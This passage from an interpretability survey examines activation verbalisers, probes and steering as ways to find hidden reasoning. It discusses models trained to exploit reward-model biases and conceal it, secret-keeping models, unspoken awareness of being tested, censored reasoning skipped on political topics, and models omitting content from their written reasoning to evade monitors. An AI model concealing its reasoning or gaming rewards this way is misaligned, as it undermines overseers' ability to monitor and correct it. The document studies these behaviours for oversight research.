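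In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbaliser the difference between a Taboo model's activation and the original model's. They first checked that it could interpret activations that had been added and subtracted. For example, given the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman", it should mention "queen". Across thousands of such analogies, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of explanations, and the subtracted word almost never did.

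Their method found the secret word for most Taboo models, and further training on differences improved its results on models not used in training. The most informative tokens came before the user's message. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at those tokens don't depend on what the user asks. The verbaliser therefore cannot have guessed the word from a later hint, and the model cannot have been using the word to answer a particular question. This is good evidence that fine-tuning left a trace of the word, but it is not evidence of reasoning.

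Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent the harder task of explaining why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had been trained on invented documents about a university study of biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and then trained to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this cause without access to the training data. With a sparse autoencoder, agents could see features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that linked them.

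The two kinds of verbaliser do not always agree. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to a released oracle and a natural language autoencoder, then had other models use the texts they produced to pick the true account of what the original model was doing. The oracle's answers were somewhat less useful for this, and the two sets of texts shared only a minority of their concepts. But the paper gave the oracle a single general request, which is not how people would normally use it.

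### Blind spots in trained oracles

Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles were worst at reading a secret-keeping model when they had trained on that model's activations, although one might expect them to be best. In tests on cooperative models trained only on the guessing game, oracles trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word as the one being tested.

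The damage was largely specific to one word. In models that kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

The oracle's activations still contained the information, and linear probes on them identified the secret word far more often than chance. Under the logit lens, the word's rank worsened in the oracle's later layers, and the oracle was often confident in a wrong answer. The word's probability recovered most when the researchers removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23. This intervention is better evidence than the probes, which might have detected the fine-tuned model rather than the word.

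One possible reason is that the secret leaves a trace in every training activation. A constant trace doesn't help the oracle answer one training question differently from another, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. Preference tuning could cause the same problem by changing activations in a similar way on every prompt. Training the oracle on the reference model and then applying it to the tuned one would be safer, provided the oracle can still read the activations after tuning.

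Blind spots are not inevitable, however. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their autoencoder from the deceptive model, and the autoencoder's explanations still sometimes mentioned the invented study.

### Guessing from the text or from memory

A verbaliser is a language model, so it can give a correct answer without finding that answer in the activation. It might recover the input text from the activation and answer from the text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. It might also answer from its own training.

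*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) showed that common tests, which ask for facts such as a country's currency, cannot rule out either explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA averaged 64% when given activations, the same as an ordinary copy of the model given only the text. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better, at 68% against 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input from activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the questions.

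They then fine-tuned models on invented people with invented attributes, so that only the target model had learned the facts. When every name and attribute was fictional, LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero. In another version, they shuffled real attributes among the people. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, the verbaliser gave answers that matched the original, stereotypical pairings more often than the shuffled ones.

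The most direct test reversed the situation by teaching the facts to the verbaliser instead of the target model. A faithful verbaliser should have reported none of them. LatentQA gave the answer it had been taught between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were lucky guesses, but none came from knowledge in the target model.

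Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of this test on their oracles, using 100 fictional people with shuffled attributes and prompts that contained only a person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models (5% without training) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but missed most of it. The facts may also have been hard to find, since the fine-tuned models answered open questions about them correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

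*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. Text inversion explained many of their apparent successes. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results are consistent with this. When the task was to detect a concept in a text, the oracle's AUC was 0.877 overall but 0.756 when the texts without the concept were on closely related topics. HARP's AUC fell less, from 0.892 to 0.856.

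Natural language autoencoders have some protection against text inversion because their explanations are shorter than many of the texts and cannot reproduce them in full. They also are not asked questions that could suggest an answer, whereas an oracle asked whether the user is Russian may say yes only because that is plausible. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. In the Haiku audit, the verbaliser started with what the deceptive model had learned about the invented study, so it could have described the study without reading it from an activation. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation affected the explanations.

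The main test of unspoken content was whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each reply and counted the reply if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of replies in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and both of the cases counted there were conversations about designing evaluations.

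Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate of detected test awareness. However, the drop could come from the verbaliser rather than the model, because a verbaliser that reconstructed the prompt could also classify a realistic one as less like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the rate rose or fell as expected. This shows that the verbaliser can detect the representation when researchers add it, but not that it was present without steering. In a blackmail scenario, the method also missed some awareness, detecting less than the model openly expressed in its text.

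Changing the explanations gives more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, adjusted related words, and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

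The researchers made a similar edit when a prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Without the edit, the model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd numbers. Neither word names a number, so it is less likely that the vector simply promoted a particular answer. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

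The best-supported discovery came from a fault the researchers had not planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the references began before the user wrote "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples.

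## Bringing out intermediate steps of reasoning

A model's activations may contain its answer before it writes a word, but the model could have recalled that answer from memory without any reasoning. For example, a model asked "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Warsaw?" could reason in two steps, from Warsaw to Poland and from Poland to the złoty. It could also go straight from "Warsaw" to "złoty", because the two words appear together in many texts. Both routes put "złoty" in the activations, so finding it there doesn't show which one the model took.

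Detecting the middle term is better evidence that a model reasoned in two steps, but it can still be weak. Suppose a probe detects "Poland" in 90% of the cases where a model goes from Warsaw to Poland to zloty. It also detects "Poland" in 60% of the cases where the model goes straight from Warsaw to zloty, since a model may represent Poland whenever it processes the word "Warsaw". Detecting "Poland" then multiplies the odds of the two-step route by only 1.5. The evidence becomes much stronger if replacing the representation of Poland with that of Japan inside the network changes the answer to yen.

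In most experiments on bringing out reasoning, researchers steer the model and check whether it then writes out its steps, rather than looking for a middle term. The written steps are easy to read, but the steering may have started the reasoning rather than revealed reasoning already under way. Writing also adds computation, because the network runs again for each new token and can use what it has already written.

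### A feature that starts a written solution

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal signal that makes a model reason in writing. They gave models school mathematics problems from GSM8K, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to work step by step. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, they found the features that differed most in strength between the two instructions at the first token of the reply. They then strengthened each candidate and kept those that made direct answers more accurate. They used one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen3 model and ten for each Gemma 3 model.

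In the main test, the researchers told the models to answer directly and strengthened the features only at the first token. The table gives accuracy on new GSM8K problems and the average reply length in tokens.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
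| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature gave 89% of the benefit of the step-by-step prompt. Strengthening random features gave an average accuracy of only 26.1%, so the choice of feature mattered. But the steered replies were about five times as long as the direct ones. In one example, steering made "Let", which often opens a worked solution, the most likely first token, in place of numbers and a dollar sign. The steering therefore started written reasoning, and the experiment gives no evidence that the unsteered model had worked through the same steps internally.

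The feature also seems to indicate a way of answering more than the quality of the reasoning. Its strength did not predict whether an answer was correct, and strengthening it after the first token had much less effect.

In the opposite test, He and colleagues removed the contribution of 25 such features from Qwen3-4B while it followed the step-by-step prompt. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies became slightly longer. This shows that a long reply is not enough for a correct answer. It is weaker evidence that these features carry out the reasoning, because the comparison with random features was done only for strengthening a feature in Llama. Removing 25 other active features might have lowered Qwen's accuracy as much.

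Steering and the step-by-step prompt both gave little or no benefit on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, so a length limit probably cut most of them off before the answer. The same limit may have lowered the model's step-by-step score on GSM8K, which would make steering look better by comparison.

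He and colleagues used 1,000 problems with known answers to choose the features, so the method isn't unsupervised. A simpler vector, the average difference between activations under the two instructions, needs answers only to set its strength. It reached 68.4% in Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) checked how much of such an effect comes from a single opening word. They trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. No layer comes after this vector, so it can affect the rest of the solution only through the words the model writes.

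The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word. Simply adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector favoured "Step" and its gain was smaller. A vector one layer earlier worked better in Qwen, mostly by changing what the final MLP did, so the opening word does not explain all of the improvement. The matching control for He and colleagues' feature would be to begin each reply with "Let" without changing the activations.

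### More or less reflection

DeepSeek-R1 is a model trained to reason at length in writing before it answers, and its distillations are smaller models trained to imitate its output. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that control reflection, in which these models check an earlier step, and backtracking, in which they switch to a different approach.

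The researchers split a distilled model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation at the end of each step. Training required no labels, but it produced 2,048 unnamed directions. To find the ones for reflection, they had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or something else, so the method was unsupervised only until the directions had to be interpreted.

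On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the model averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering. Steering in one direction lowered this to 58.6 at the strongest setting, and steering in the other raised it to 166.9. In one example, the model converted a point to polar coordinates and gave the same correct answer with two, four or six reflection steps, so at least some of the written checking made no difference to the answer.

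Zhang and colleagues found another direction without labelling any behaviour, by searching for a combination of features that made the model's next-token predictions more certain. This direction reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one problem out of 30. This is the least supervised result of its kind, although people still had to choose certainty as the target.

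All these directions came from the last layer, so they can influence later reasoning only by changing which words the model writes. With the certainty direction, for example, fewer steps began with "Wait" and more began with numbers. The model was already reasoning in writing, and steering made it write more or fewer steps of a certain kind but did not reveal any checking it had done silently.

### What base models already contain

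A base model might be able to carry out these steps before it is trained to reason at length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* with a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, to sort 430,122 sentences written by reasoning models into a small number of categories, and had a language model describe each category. For each category, they trained a steering vector to make the base model write what the reasoning model had written. They also trained one vector for the general style of the reasoning model's solutions.

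The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the text so far. At each token, the reasoning model's activations determined which category of step should come next, and the system added the matching vector to the base model. It tried several strengths of the vector and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 63.4% and the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 86.4%. The hybrid solved 84.4%, recovering 91% of the gap while steering 12% of the tokens. But the result varied greatly between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, which is 3.5% of the gap to the reasoning model's 79.8%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the hybrid of the same two models recovered 56% of the gap.

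The general style vector alone raised Qwen2.5-32B to 76.8%, which accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Adding category vectors at random times gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. The last seven or so points therefore depended on using the right vector at the right time.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models mainly learn when to use abilities that base models already have. They argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of different problems. This is convincing for the vectors, but the reasoning model also influenced which tokens the hybrid kept, so it helped the base model with more than timing. If a solution had 60 steered tokens with eight candidates each, these choices could pass on up to 180 bits, far more than a numerical answer contains. The base model still did much of the reasoning, and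 the poor result with random vectors suggests that choosing between tokens was not enough on its own.

This method used no labels for correct answers, but the reasoning model's text served as detailed examples. Like the GSM8K experiments, it led models to write out their reasoning. It supports the view that some base models can carry out the steps when their activations are changed, but does not show that they compute those steps when they answer normally.

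Ward, Lin and colleagues found that the base model Llama-3.1-8B had a representation related to backtracking but did not use it in the same way as a version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o mark the sentences where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, then ran the text through the base model. From its layer 10 activations, they computed the average difference between tokens shortly before backtracking and other tokens. Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made it write "Wait" and "But" much more often. Adding it to the base model's activations did not make that model backtrack.

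A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the base model's vector, and it also caused backtracking only in the distilled model. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector did not directly promote the word "Wait" at early and middle layers, and random noise had only a small effect. The distilled model's later layers must therefore have responded to the direction in a way that the base model's later layers did not.

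Ward and colleagues conclude that training gave an existing representation a new use. This is the reverse of the rerouting that Li and colleagues saw in small networks, where the decision stopped depending on information that training had left in place. Ward and colleagues could not establish what the direction represents, and their tests for something like uncertainty were inconclusive. Because the base model was processing DeepSeek-R1's text, the direction may represent signs that someone else's solution is going wrong. The experiment caused extra backtracking in the distilled model and provides no evidence that the base model backtracks silently.

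The result seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' success in steering base models, but they trained their vectors specifically to produce reasoning text, while an average difference only captures how two sets of activations differ. Llama-3.1-8B was also the model on which their hybrid recovered least on MATH500.

### Skipped reasoning on political subjects

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are a case closer to suppression by training, because they usually write out their reasoning but often skip it on politically sensitive subjects. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three of these models 1,455 prompts that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable, along with harmless prompts and requests for harmful help. They counted a model as skipping its reasoning when it closed the reasoning section immediately after opening it.

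| Distillation | Skipped: sensitive | Skipped: harmless | Skipped: harmful | Refused: sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 59.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 7B | 75.3% | 2.4% | 5.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, 32B | 74.8% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 43.6% |

Nearly all the refusals on sensitive subjects came without reasoning. For another 33 to 44% of the sensitive prompts, the models skipped their reasoning but still answered. Counting only refusals would have missed these answers, which often followed the Chinese government's position.

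The models' own output gives a convenient measure of skipping. After the marker that opens the reasoning section, a double line break means that the model will skip its reasoning, and a single one means that it will reason as usual. Cyberey and Evans define the score

s = P(double line break) − P(single line break).

If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is 0.85. The steering vector was the difference between two weighted averages of activations, one over prompts with high scores and the other over prompts with strongly negative scores. Prompts with more extreme scores got more weight. Nobody had to label the prompts, because the scores came from the model's own predictions, but people did choose the subjects and notice that the line breaks were informative.

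Steering the 7B model away from skipping its reasoning made it reason again. In one published example, it listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject. In another, about Taiwan, the unsteered model defended the One-China principle. With moderate steering it reasoned about the complexity of the question, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. An answer that changes with steering strength is poor evidence of one hidden view. The Tiananmen example is more informative because people can check the reasons against other sources. Cyberey and Evans do not give an accuracy rate for the steered answers.

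To prevent skipping, DeepSeek already recommends a simple fix: beginning the reply with the opening marker and a single line break. This opening is a natural control for the steering vector, like the word "To" in Sinii and colleagues' experiment. If this opening produced the same answers as the vector, the vector would have done little beyond starting the written reasoning.

The large difference between subjects is good evidence that the models learned to skip reasoning selectively. Cyberey and Evans suggest that the models' developer may have introduced this as a separate form of censorship. DeepSeek-R1's training included a stage of reinforcement learning in which the developer assessed both the reasoning and the answer for safety, and the distilled models may have picked up the resulting habit. But the study did not compare versions from before and after that stage, so it cannot identify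 the cause. It also did not look for intermediate steps in the activations when the reasoning section was empty, so it cannot show whether the models computed the steps without writing them out or produced a familiar answer without computing them.

### Recognising a test without saying so

A model may also represent a fact about its situation that never appears in its reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied one example, awareness of being tested, in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 contrast pairs. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other to an AI evaluator. The pairs are in effect labels, since the researchers knew which prompt was which.

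At its best layer, the probe separated real user prompts from honesty benchmark prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet GPT-5.4 classified at least 93.9% of each model's replies to 1,000 benchmark prompts as showing no awareness of being tested. Most of the other replies contained only weak or ambiguous signs of it.

These figures do not show that the models silently recognised the test in most cases. User prompts and benchmark prompts differ in subject, style and length, and the probe may respond partly to those differences even though its training pairs were closely matched. The probe also failed to predict which replies would mention a test. Its absolute rank correlation with GPT-5.4's scores was at most 0.19 across models and layers, and random directions reached similar values.

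Steering towards the evaluation side made models mention tests more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.2 for OLMo-3-32B. However, the steering direction came from prompts about an AI evaluator, so adding it might introduce the idea of an evaluator to a model that did not already have it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 had the same limitation.

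OLMo-3's public checkpoints allow a more direct check for suppression. The table gives the percentage of replies that show any sign of awareness at each stage of training.

| Stage | OLMo-3-7B | OLMo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The results give little support to the idea that post-training taught the models to hide their awareness of being tested. If it had, these percentages should have fallen while the probe continued to work. Both rose after supervised fine-tuning, and the probe's direction hardly changed after that. DPO lowered the percentage in the smaller model but not in the larger one. The base models answered without a reasoning section, which makes them harder to compare with the final versions.

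### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A network can also do a lot of reasoning internally without being trained to hide it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model solved problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

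Problems of that length usually need several intermediate results, so the network is probably computing some of them in its activations. Solving such problems without written reasoning is much stronger evidence of hidden reasoning than recalling a single answer, though it does not show what the steps are or where they occur. An empty reasoning section is therefore no longer a good sign that a model hasn't reasoned.

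AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, they asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, as 凤凰网科技 reports, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit the content, the test measures their ability to do so and does not show how often they do it in ordinary use.

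A model may leave out reasoning steps simply because it can solve the problem without writing them down. Better pretraining might give it that ability even if no reward ever discouraged writing the steps.

Training discourages reasoning when it makes a model less likely to write steps it used to write. Suppose the reference model writes out its steps in 90% of replies on some subject, and raters give one extra point of reward to replies that skip them. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.25, the optimum derived earlier multiplies the odds of writing the steps by exp(−4), from 9 to about 0.16, so the tuned model writes them in only 14% of replies. The reward depends only on the text, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the network still computes the steps in the other 86%.

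The two causes can look the same in a finished model. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra may need to write less down, or its training may have made such statements less likely. Telling these apart requires checkpoints from before and after the relevant training. Anyone can download these for OLMo-3, but only OpenAI has them for Astra.

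## Ruling out artefacts of the probe or the steering

A result is an artefact if it comes from the probe, the steering or the verbaliser rather than from the model under study. Artefacts are easy to miss because they often look like what the researcher hoped to find, such as a highly accurate probe or a fluent answer that seems to reveal a secret. Researchers can catch many of them by checking that the method fails in cases where it should.

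### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to do a task that the model's activations don't already solve. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

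A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This probe's accuracy on the real tags was therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

The random labels in a control task must follow a pattern that a probe could learn. If a researcher gives each statement its own random label and tests on new statements, no probe can beat chance, so the control rules out nothing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) omits this condition when it describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs. For a truth probe, the researcher could label every statement about Paris "true" and every statement about Oslo "false", then test on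 new statements about the same cities. A high score would mean the probe can memorise a label for each subject. It might therefore do well on the real task because some subjects have more true statements than others.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Patches from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. In one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

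Control tasks are less informative when the probe is itself a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested such a probe, which scored 74.5% on random tags. By selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A powerful probe can learn random tags and still rely on the activations for the real task. Activation verbalisers are also language models, so their selectivity would be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations.

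### Probes that read the wording

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they reflect the prompt's wording as well as anything the model has worked out. A classifier given only the text shows how well the wording alone predicts the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both such a classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

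Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything, as a booking does. They trained the probes and three text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, then tested them on 920 ordinary requests and 220 with misleading wording. One misleading request quoted a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the figure it asked for was already in the request.

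The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three predictions were right. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Classifier using words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Classifier that also uses character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
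| Llama's own classification | 68.0% | not reported |

The text alone was enough to classify most ordinary requests. Misleading wording cut the probe's accuracy by about a third, so the probe had relied partly on surface cues. But its lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points on ordinary requests to 22 on misleadingly worded ones, which suggests that it also detected something the text classifiers missed.

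Choo and colleagues also found that the probe beat Llama's own classification by 26 points, and they describe the information as present but not reliably expressed. Yet the simplest text classifier, which had no access to Llama's activations, beat Llama by 15 points. Much of the gap may come from the 1,600 labelled examples, which taught the classifiers how the researchers applied their definitions. Llama received the definitions and only four examples.

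In a study of hidden reasoning, the text classifier also needs everything the model has written so far. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a classifier that used the input text. The probes were only slightly better before the model reasoned in writing, but much better afterwards. The paper concludes that the model represents more information about its decision during the reasoning. But the classifier was not given the written reasoning, so the probes may have done better partly because the activations reflected information in that text.

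A probe can outperform a text-based classifier and still add little information beyond the model's output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which physics problems make a model sensitive to a misleading shortcut. Its probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11 in AUC, but beat a predictor based on the entropy of the model's output by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). In *Before the Choice* (2026), a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice between two actions scored 0.195, while the probe scored 0.020. *Before the Choice* notes that this failure does not prove that the model lacks an internal representation of the probe's target.

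Bersia and Gaintseva used a stricter control for their secret-keeping models. They sent every model the same request for a hint and forced each one to give the same neutral reply. The text was identical for every secret, so a verbaliser that named the right word could not have inferred it from the text.

### Concepts named in the prompt

A prompt that forbids a concept has to mention or describe it, which makes the concept easy to find in the activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested 17 concepts with 136 prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment". They gave each prompt alone, with an instruction to include the concept (a white bear, in this example), or with an instruction not to mention it. Llama-3.1-8B stopped using the forbidden words when instructed not to. They averaged the activations over the tokens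 and measured the concept with a probe. At layer 1, the average score was 0.160 when the prompt did not name the concept, 0.761 when the prompt asked for the concept and 0.792 when the prompt forbade it.

A probe that only detected the words "white bear" in the prompt would give similar results. Forbidding the concept had its largest effect at layer 1, where the network has done little processing, and the probe gave almost the same score whether the prompt requested the concept or forbade it.

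The researchers also forbade a description, "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", instead of the name. The score was still 0.664, so the probe did not depend on the name alone. But a model that understands the description will represent a polar bear whether or not it is holding back a thought about one. Replies under the direct ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept (by 0.012 on the paper's similarity measure) than replies to the plain prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that their results are correlational and do not show what role the representations play in generating the reply.

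A useful control would mention the concept for an unrelated reason, for example by saying that the exercise comes from White Bear Publishing. If the probe scored as high on that prompt, the mention alone could explain the result, without the ban. An experiment on preference tuning should not name or describe the suppressed content, because tuning can make a model avoid a subject without being told to.

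### The best of many layers

If researchers try a probe at many layers and report the best result, a useless probe can appear to work. With 100 balanced test questions, guessing has an average accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If 32 layers gave independent results, the best would score about 60% on average. With 1,000 questions, the best would score about 53%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but researchers often also try several tokens, penalties and prompts, which increases it.

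*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model. Some principal components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual significance level of 0.05. If a researcher tested 600 components unrelated to the reviews at that level, about 30 would appear significant by chance.

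The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. Choo and colleagues chose their layers on 160 validation requests before running the test. *Why2Speak* used nested cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part with a layer chosen using the others. Mack took the same precaution when steering the password-locked mathematics model. This is impossible without labels, so a researcher who has not fixed the settings in advance should report the results for every setting.

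### Probes that miss information

Many probes penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, but this penalty can also make them miss real patterns. Suppose one number in the activation has a variance of 1 and is exactly the value that the probe should predict. The probe needs a weight of 1 on that number. If preference tuning shrinks the number to 0.03 of its size, the probe needs a weight of about 33 to make the same prediction, and the penalty discourages weights that large.

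Ridge regression discourages such a weight by adding λw² to the average squared error, where w is the weight and λ sets the size of the penalty. If s is the factor by which the number has shrunk, the best penalised prediction is the true value multiplied by

s² / (s² + λ).

With λ = 0.01, the ridge shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ) is 0.99 at full size (s = 1), and R² is almost 1. At s = 0.03, the factor is only 0.08, and R² falls to 0.16. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so it uses the larger weight needed at s = 0.03 and still predicts perfectly.

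Li and colleagues showed with their belief states that a researcher who uses only ridge regression can wrongly conclude that most of the information is gone. They scaled the nuisance component to 0.03 of its size and adjusted the readout to compensate, which preserved the information. Ordinary least squares still gave an R² of 0.954, but ridge regression gave 0.139.

Rescaling each number in the activation to the same variance, as many researchers do, may not be enough, because some directions can still vary much less than others. Suppose two numbers are z + 0.03x and z − 0.03x, where z varies as much as x. After rescaling, x still appears only in the small difference between them. Li and colleagues instead whitened the activations, which gives all directions equal variance, and used no penalty.

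That solution needs a lot of data. If an activation has more numbers than there are training examples, an unpenalised linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* had 784 questions and 2,048 numbers per activation, so it kept only the 16 directions with the most variance. This reduces overfitting, but it would discard a component that tuning had shrunk. With so few examples, a researcher could add an artificial signal of known size to the activations and check whether the probe finds it. If the probe misses that signal, its failure to find suppressed information is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

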